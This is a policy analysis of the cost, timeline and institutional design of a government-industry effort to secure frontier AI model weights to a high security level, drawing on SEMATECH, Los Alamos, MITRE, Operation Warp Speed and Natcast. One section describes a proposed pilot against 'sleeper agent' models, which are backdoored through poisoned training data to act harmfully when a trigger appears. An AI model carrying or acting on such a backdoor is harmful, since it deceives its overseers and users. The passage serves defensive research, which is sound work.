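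These sums are small beside what the industry spends. The institute reports that American data center operators plan to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, some analysts expect capital spending by the largest cloud companies alone to pass $1 trillion by 2027. If that is a yearly figure, the entire budget equals about 9 to 16 days of their spending. Research and pilots together cost $0.8 billion to $3.4 billion, equal to about 7 to 30 hours of that spending.

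The same sums are very large for the agencies that might manage the work. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the AI Action Plan. Even the low estimate for research and pilots is 55 times CAISI's current budget.

The budget also omits lost productivity, which may matter more to a company than construction costs. Gekker and colleagues suggest that a secure weight module should slow a model by less than 10 percent. If SL5 wasted 10 percent of the capacity in the ten data centers, it would waste $2 billion of the original investment. Slower research could cost far more, but nobody has a reliable estimate. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration.

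### What $250 million would buy

The Institute for Progress has proposed a smaller, related effort, a $250 million pilot targeting "sleeper agents", which are AI models that behave normally until a secret phrase or condition triggers harmful behavior. An attacker could create one by slipping material into the training data. The pilot would pay one set of teams to attack leading companies' data and training processes, and another to test how well existing tools can stop such attacks.

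The office would have fewer than 200 full-time staff, and about 80 percent of the program's work would go to outside companies and researchers. For the pilot, that implies roughly $200 million in outside contracts, nearly three times SSITH's budget. The money would pay for experiments and expertise, but not for a secure building or a new chip. Detecting sabotaged models also does nothing to prevent model theft.

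If the pilot worked, the institute would expand it into a multibillion-dollar program that could include the hardware supply chain and software infrastructure. That is similar in scale to the research and pilots in the budget above. The two efforts would overlap enough to share some testing, but the $250 million is not an estimate of what SL5 would cost.

### What money can speed up

The critical path is the chain of tasks that determines a project's earliest finishing date. Extra money shortens the project only if it speeds up a task on that path. The example below assumes that funding is available and work begins in January 2027.

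| Step | Small inference site using existing chips | Training site using new secure chips |
|---|---|---|
| Design and prototyping | 1 year | 3 years, including manufacture of the chip |
| Construction | 1 year | 2 years, alongside the chip work |
| Hostile testing and repairs | 6 months | 1 year |
| Activation | Included in testing | 6 months |
| Finish | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |

Apart from the Task Force's six months, the durations are assumptions, so their match with the five-year estimate is not independent evidence for it. The example does show why a larger construction budget might not help. If the training site's building were finished a year early, the chips would not yet be available.

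Chip design is probably the hardest task to speed up. A buyer can pay for more engineers and for several designs at once, but a chipmaker still has to settle the design, manufacture the chip, test it and correct mistakes in that order. Thiergart and colleagues warn that AI companies must tell a chipmaker their security needs while it is planning the architecture, because they cannot influence it afterwards. An early commitment to buy would therefore help more than a large payment later. At NVIDIA's recent pace, missing one chip generation could add roughly two years.

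Money can do more to shorten the work on tamper resistance, which could take anywhere from 18 months to four years. A government could fund competing enclosures and pay several teams to attack them, but each successful attack would still require a redesign and another test.

Security clearances depend mainly on government capacity and rules. Congress could pay for more investigators, and agencies could give priority to key AI staff, as Nevo recommends. An AI company cannot pay to speed up its employees' clearances, and more money would not make foreign engineers eligible under the existing rules.

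**Construction** goes faster with more money, but only up to a point. A developer can hire more crews, order equipment early and buy spares. But generators and transformers already have long delivery times, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, argues that moving data center supply chains to the United States "will take years". According to TIME, the report warns that China could delay shipments of such parts during a crisis. The report also estimates that a $20,000 attack could shut a $2 billion data center for six months to a year.

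Thiergart thinks there is no time to move the supply chain and would add other protections to compensate for risky parts. That would save years but require more inspection and monitoring.

The cheapest way to save time is to include security in data centers that companies are already planning. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy notes that this costs less than adding it later, and that some features are impossible to add once the building is finished. For example, a company could leave space for shielded racks and separate entrances without buying the racks yet. RAND advised companies that need several security levels within a few years to start the slowest measures early, while they finish the lower levels.

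## Ways to organize joint government and industry research

If a training site takes five years to reach SL5, the work will run longer than a presidential term, so the organization building it has to last through at least one presidential election. The US government has organized joint research with industry in at least five ways, and each has a real example to judge it by.

| Form and case | Who pays | Who decides | Who owns the results | Who may see them | What protects it from politics |
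|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry consortium: SEMATECH | Government and members, half each | Members | Divided by contract; suppliers sell the products | Members first | Members' own money |
| Government-owned laboratory: Los Alamos | Mainly the Energy Department | The department sets tasks; a contractor runs the site | Often the contractor, with a government license | Cleared staff, or the public for open science | Buildings, staff and a lasting mission |
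| Federally funded research center: MITRE | Government agencies | Agencies ask the questions; the center answers them | Often the center, with government rights of use | Whoever the agency allows | Renewable agreements of up to five years |
| Advance purchase: Operation Warp Speed | Government | Officials pick products; companies develop them | Companies | Regulators, then the public | Signed orders |
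| New nonprofit: Natcast | Commerce Department and members' fees | The nonprofit, under an agreement with Commerce | It closed before producing much | Members, under the plan | A ten-year agreement, which failed |

### A consortium with matching funds

Japan overtook the United States in semiconductor production in 1985. Two years later, 14 American companies, including Intel and IBM, formed SEMATECH to improve their manufacturing technology. The Defense Department paid half of its $200 million annual budget, partly because an advisory board had warned that the industry's decline might threaten national security, according to the National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003).

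GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a review by Congress's audit office, concluded that SEMATECH worked well largely because its members led it. The members set the research program and lent SEMATECH about 60 percent of its technical staff, usually for two years. DARPA attended board meetings without being a member and exerted its influence through funding. Before paying in 1988, it made SEMATECH promise to produce a detailed operating plan and to spend at least 20 percent of the budget on outside research.

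SEMATECH's first plan still gave too little support to equipment suppliers. The consortium meant to spend more than 80 percent of its budget internally, mostly on building and using its own chip factory. In 1989, an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40 percent of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, a share low enough to threaten those suppliers' survival. SEMATECH then shifted money to suppliers, and about 48 percent of its 1991 budget went to outside research, mainly at those firms. By September 1992, it was using only about 60 percent of its factory's capacity. A consortium made up only of AI companies could make the same mistake, since SL5 depends on firms that make chips, server racks and encryptors.

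By mid-1992, SEMATECH was on schedule to show that it could make state-of-the-art chips with only American equipment. That would let the industry match Japan in equipment but not surpass it, and Japanese factories still had lower costs. American companies had stopped losing market share, but GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* found it unclear how much of this was due to SEMATECH.

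The government's actual share was somewhat more than half because, according to an audit review in the same GAO *Federal Research* series, at least two members had charged part of their contributions to government contracts as overhead. Nobody had set criteria for ending federal support. GAO's *Financial Management* (1995) reported that SEMATECH had decided not to seek certain government funding after 1996. SEMATECH carried on with its members' money, and is the only one of the five cases that stopped needing its federal grant.

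### A government laboratory run by a contractor

The Energy Department owns Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, and spends roughly $5 billion a year there. A contractor employs the staff and manages the work. The University of California was the sole contractor from 1943 until 2006, when a company formed by the university and several engineering firms took over.

This arrangement lets the government replace a bad contractor without losing the laboratory. In 2014, a waste drum that Los Alamos had packed with the wrong absorbent burst in an underground repository, which then closed for nearly three years. The department cut the contractor's fee for that year to about $6 million, a tenth of the maximum, and later put the contract out to bid. A new contractor took over in 2018, and most of the staff stayed.

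Security has been expensive and disruptive even under government ownership. In 2004, Los Alamos halted most of its work after two classified disks seemed to be missing. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed. Official estimates of the shutdown's cost ranged from about $120 million to $370 million. An AI company would find it hard to accept a stoppage of several months over an inventory error.

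A commission created by Congress reported in 2015 that the department had damaged trust and added cost by directing how its laboratories worked as well as what they worked on. It wanted the department to set the goals and leave the methods to the contractors. An SL5 site would need the same division, but the government would have to require some methods, such as limits on outgoing data.

### An independent research center

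A federally funded research and development center is a private organization with a long-term agreement to do research for the government or advise it. Purchasing rules let it see sensitive government plans and companies' confidential data. In return, it has to avoid conflicts of interest, and it can't normally manufacture products or use its access to compete with companies.

MITRE, the nonprofit that built the Air Force's demonstration security kernel in the 1970s, runs six of these centers and takes in about $2 billion a year. In 1996 it moved its other work into a separate company to protect the centers' independence. One center, which NIST has sponsored since 2014, works only on cybersecurity.

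MITRE also keeps the public list of known software flaws that security teams around the world rely on. In April 2025, it warned that its government contract for the list was about to lapse, and CISA extended it for 11 months at the last moment. That spring, the government canceled other MITRE contracts, and MITRE announced more than 400 layoffs in Virginia. MITRE's independence from industry therefore left it dependent on government budgets. Oversight is also uneven. GAO found in 2008 that agencies supervised their centers in different ways and didn't regularly share what worked.

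### An advance purchase

A vaccine maker normally waits for trial results before it starts large-scale production, because a failed trial would make the doses worthless. In May 2020, the US health and defense departments started Operation Warp Speed to take on that financial risk for COVID-19 vaccines. They backed six candidates and paid for manufacturing during the trials. By October, the program had a reported budget of as much as $18 billion.

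The contracts divided the risk differently. Pfizer paid for its own development, and the government agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion only if regulators authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Moderna received nearly $1 billion for development and a $1.5 billion order. Both companies kept their main patents.

Regulators authorized both vaccines in December 2020 and a third in February 2021. Manufacturing was slower than planned. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March, according to GAO. The next administration dropped the program's name but kept the orders. Later vaccine research had less protection from cancellation. In August 2025, the health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, that used the same technology.

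A similar order could give a chipmaker a reason to build a secure accelerator. Suppose the design costs $500 million, the high estimate in the budget above, and the chipmaker sees a 50 percent chance that the chip will pass a hostile test. The order would have to bring in an extra $1 billion if the chip passed, or $10,000 for each of 100,000 chips, just for the chipmaker to break even on average.

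The comparison with vaccines is imperfect because chip security is harder to test. A trial can measure how well a vaccine works, but a chip that withstands six months of attack might still fail against a state that works on it for years. The buyer could therefore withhold part of the payment until the chip has survived later rounds of attack.

### A nonprofit that lost its funding

Congress ordered the Commerce Department to create a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a public-private consortium for chip research and prototypes. Natcast, a nonprofit set up in 2023, was to run it with up to $7.4 billion over the next decade. By August 2025, Natcast had registered 200 companies and universities as members, planned three facilities and awarded $825 million for one of them.

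That month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Natcast that its funding agreement was void. Lutnick (2025) argued in *Natcast CEO Letter* that the previous administration had violated federal law by establishing Natcast. The legal ground was that agencies may not establish corporations, according to The Star's *US Commerce voids Biden's $7.4 billion semiconductor research grant deal* (2025). The Department of Commerce immediately put NIST in charge of the center, and Natcast laid off its entire staff in September.

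In August 2026, GAO reported that the change had set planning back by at least two years and led to $64.1 million in closing costs. Commerce published a new charter in April 2026, under which it will run the center itself. As of May, it had not yet discussed the center with the defense or energy departments, although the law requires both to be involved. Commerce accepted a GAO recommendation to produce a detailed plan within a year.

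The dispute was political as well as legal. Lutnick called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists, and the final agreement dated from the last days before President Trump's inauguration. MyChesCo's *Commerce Department Shifts Control of National Semiconductor Technology Center* reported that the agreement limited the government's right to end the deal, but that Commerce declared those limits unenforceable too. A long contract is therefore weak protection if an administration can challenge its legal basis.

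SEMATECH had a firmer legal basis. Companies created it, and Congress authorized its grants by statute four months later. A new AI security organization would be legally safer if companies created it and Congress then authorized its grants, or if Congress established it by name. Congress could still stop funding it, but a federal department would find it much harder to declare it illegal.

### Four ways to get companies to adopt security

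Developing a secure product does not ensure that anyone uses it, as Morello's history shows. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and draws on them to outline four governance models for AI. These models could operate alongside any of the research organizations above.

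| Model | What binds the company | Security | Compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new law, with inspections and penalties | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Conditions for selling to the government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Rules that members agree to follow | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
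| Self-regulation with government help | Nothing beyond the company's own choices | Low | Low | Light |

The ratings are the RAND team's judgments, not measurements. The mandatory model would sort companies by the computing power they use for training. Companies that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would face the strictest rules, and the government would run its own attacks on their systems.

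Fines alone might not persuade a rich company to comply. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting at $10 million for a critical violation and adding perhaps $5 million a day, with a cap of about 2 percent of annual revenue. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million cap after 78 days. The cap is less than half the cost of the hypothetical $1 billion security upgrade discussed earlier, so the regulator's power to halt training would matter more than fines.

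Even under the mandatory model, the goal is generally only SL3 and SL4. The federal-use model would require SL5 for AI that handles Secret and Top Secret data, but a company could avoid the requirement by refusing that work.

The weaker organizational models depend on companies checking themselves or one another, which has often failed. Health officials found widespread violations when they began auditing organizations that had been assessing their own data security. Mitch and colleagues studied industry-led regimes for electricity and payment cards, and these still relied on powers authorized by government. The AI industry has no such backing, although peer pressure would be easier to apply because there are few companies.

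Self-regulation could start sooner than the other arrangements. Government hackers once spent eight months testing a federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which a company's defenders watch the attackers work. But cuts in 2025 reduced CISA's testing staff, so the government may have few people to send.

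### What a partnership would need

Gekker and colleagues make the same recommendations for all of these forms. Security agencies and companies should develop a shared picture of the threat. The government should provide enough grants, tax relief or purchase commitments that companies don't bear most of the cost of protecting the country. A written agreement should settle who decides on standards, spending and operations. Independent auditors, perhaps under a joint board, should check the work. The commitment should last more than five years and have support from both parties.

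SEMATECH came closest on shared costs and decision rights, and its members' money gave it some protection from Congress. The multi-year commitment is the hardest to secure because Congress usually approves spending one year at a time. Gekker and colleagues note that contracts for public-private partnerships often exceed 20 years, but Natcast's planned ten-year agreement ended after months. GAO advised in 1992 that the partners should agree at the start on what would end federal funding, and that advice still applies. For SL5, funding could end once at least two suppliers sell a tested product without a subsidy.

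### Problems specific to AI companies

#### Foreign staff

Foreign researchers cannot get a formal security clearance. *America's Superintelligence Project* reports that a large fraction of researchers at the top American laboratories are Chinese citizens, whom the Chinese government could pressure through their families. Excluding them all would slow the research and would still leave American citizens with similar ties in the program.

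The best reply is to vet people without requiring security clearances. Mitch and colleagues propose that the government check for links to foreign intelligence agencies and pass the findings to the company, which would decide on access. In another version, the government would tell the company only whether the person passed. Nevo points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for nuclear plant workers as a precedent. The version that shares findings would need new legal authority, and any check may miss a spy who isn't in government files. A pilot facility could reduce the problem by letting foreign researchers design experiments outside the weight enclave, without access to the weights.

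#### Rivals sharing plans

Competitors that compare technical plans risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrict competition. SEMATECH was partly protected by the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which covers registered research ventures. Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses plus legal costs, instead of three times its losses.

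The law would suit joint work on tamper-resistant racks or chip inspection. It doesn't protect exchanges of price or sales information that the research doesn't require, and an agreement to delay new models until everyone reached SL5 would be much riskier. Congress could instead impose such a delay on every company, so rivals wouldn't need to agree to one.

Companies might also fear giving away secrets. SEMATECH's members found that many of them were protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with the same problems. Security teams at AI companies may well find the same, since their companies buy chips from a few suppliers and face the same foreign intelligence services. Mitch and colleagues also want Congress to clarify that the legal protections for sharing cyber-threat information cover AI companies.

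#### Ownership of inventions

Under federal law and policy, a company can usually keep the patent on an invention it makes with federal research money, while the government gets a free license to use it. This gives the company a reason to turn the invention into a product. It could also let one AI company deny its rivals a security measure that the public helped pay for.

As a compromise, SEMATECH required suppliers that took its development money to sell the resulting equipment only to its members for a year. That hurt suppliers who needed customers worldwide, so in 1991 SEMATECH instead gave members priority in buying the equipment. For AI security, even a short delay is hard to justify, because a thief can steal from whichever company lacks the protection. Public money should therefore come with a duty to license security inventions to all American developers on the same terms. The companies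 would keep their models, training methods and unrelated chip designs.

#### Advisers who sell what they recommend

The people who know most about AI security often work for companies that sell it. Besides the authors from Irregular, one of Gekker's co-authors helped found Watertight AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and the agenda's recommendations could expand its market. Operation Warp Speed had a similar problem because its chief adviser, Moncef Slaoui, a former executive at the drugmaker GSK, kept shares in the company while the program funded a GSK vaccine.

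Dividing the work is a better way to manage conflicts of interest than excluding everyone with a financial stake, which would leave out much of the expertise. Vendors can explain what is technically possible, but an independent center should write the final specification, and people with no stake in the product should test it. The center must also be free to publish unwelcome results about its government sponsor, as far as secrecy allows, because agencies also have budgets and reputations to protect.

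#### Security as a route to state control

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build advanced AI. *Soft Nationalization* argues that outright government ownership is unlikely and that officials would gain control gradually through many separate policies. Security rules could be one of these policies, since an agency with the power to keep people out of a data center can also use it to stop research.

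Recent events make this fear reasonable. After closing Natcast, Commerce took a "venture-capital approach" to the center's money, in the words of Zhang (2025), a reporter for the science policy service FYI. By July 2026, it had awarded $900 million in chip research funds to three companies and required each to give the government equity. A secure-hardware grant on those terms would make the government a part owner of the company that received it, as it already is of Intel.

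The best reply is that weak security can also lead to government control. If a foreign state stole a dangerous model, the U.S. government would be under pressure to take over laboratories quickly, with few agreed limits. A partnership formed earlier could put limits in writing. The agency that tests security should have no power to approve models, the company should keep its weights, and any emergency power should expire unless Congress renews it. Congress should put these limits in a statute, since Commerce's treatment of Natcast shows that a contract may do little to restrain a later administration.

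Some companies also want clearer federal rules. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for a "durable federal framework" in place of voluntary commitments and isolated interventions. OpenAI has a commercial interest in uniform rules, but such rules would also make it harder for an official to invent conditions for a single company.

### Matching the form to the job

Research on secure accelerators and tamper-resistant enclosures suits a consortium with matching funds. AI companies know what would slow their work too much, and chipmakers know what they can manufacture. Both should have votes from the start, so the consortium doesn't repeat SEMATECH's early neglect of suppliers. DARPA could fund riskier ideas separately or offer a prize for them. Once a design works, an advance order would give a chipmaker a customer, which Morello lacked.

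Government ownership with private operation suits a pilot facility, and Nevo also chooses it for full-scale sites. A national laboratory already has guards, land and experience with secrets, and the government can replace the operator if it performs badly. The contract should give AI companies a say in daily operations and let them remove their models when the pilot ends. At many of the Energy Department's shared research facilities, a company can already keep its results private if it pays the full cost, or work free of charge if it publishes. The pilot could offer the same choice for everything except the security lessons, which every developer needs.

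A federally funded research center should do the testing, with support from government hackers. The center could see both classified information about threats and companies' confidential designs, and its rules would bar it from selling the products it evaluates. It should not run the pilot, because it would then be evaluating its own work. Several agencies should fund it under multi-year agreements, so that one canceled contract could not stop the tests.
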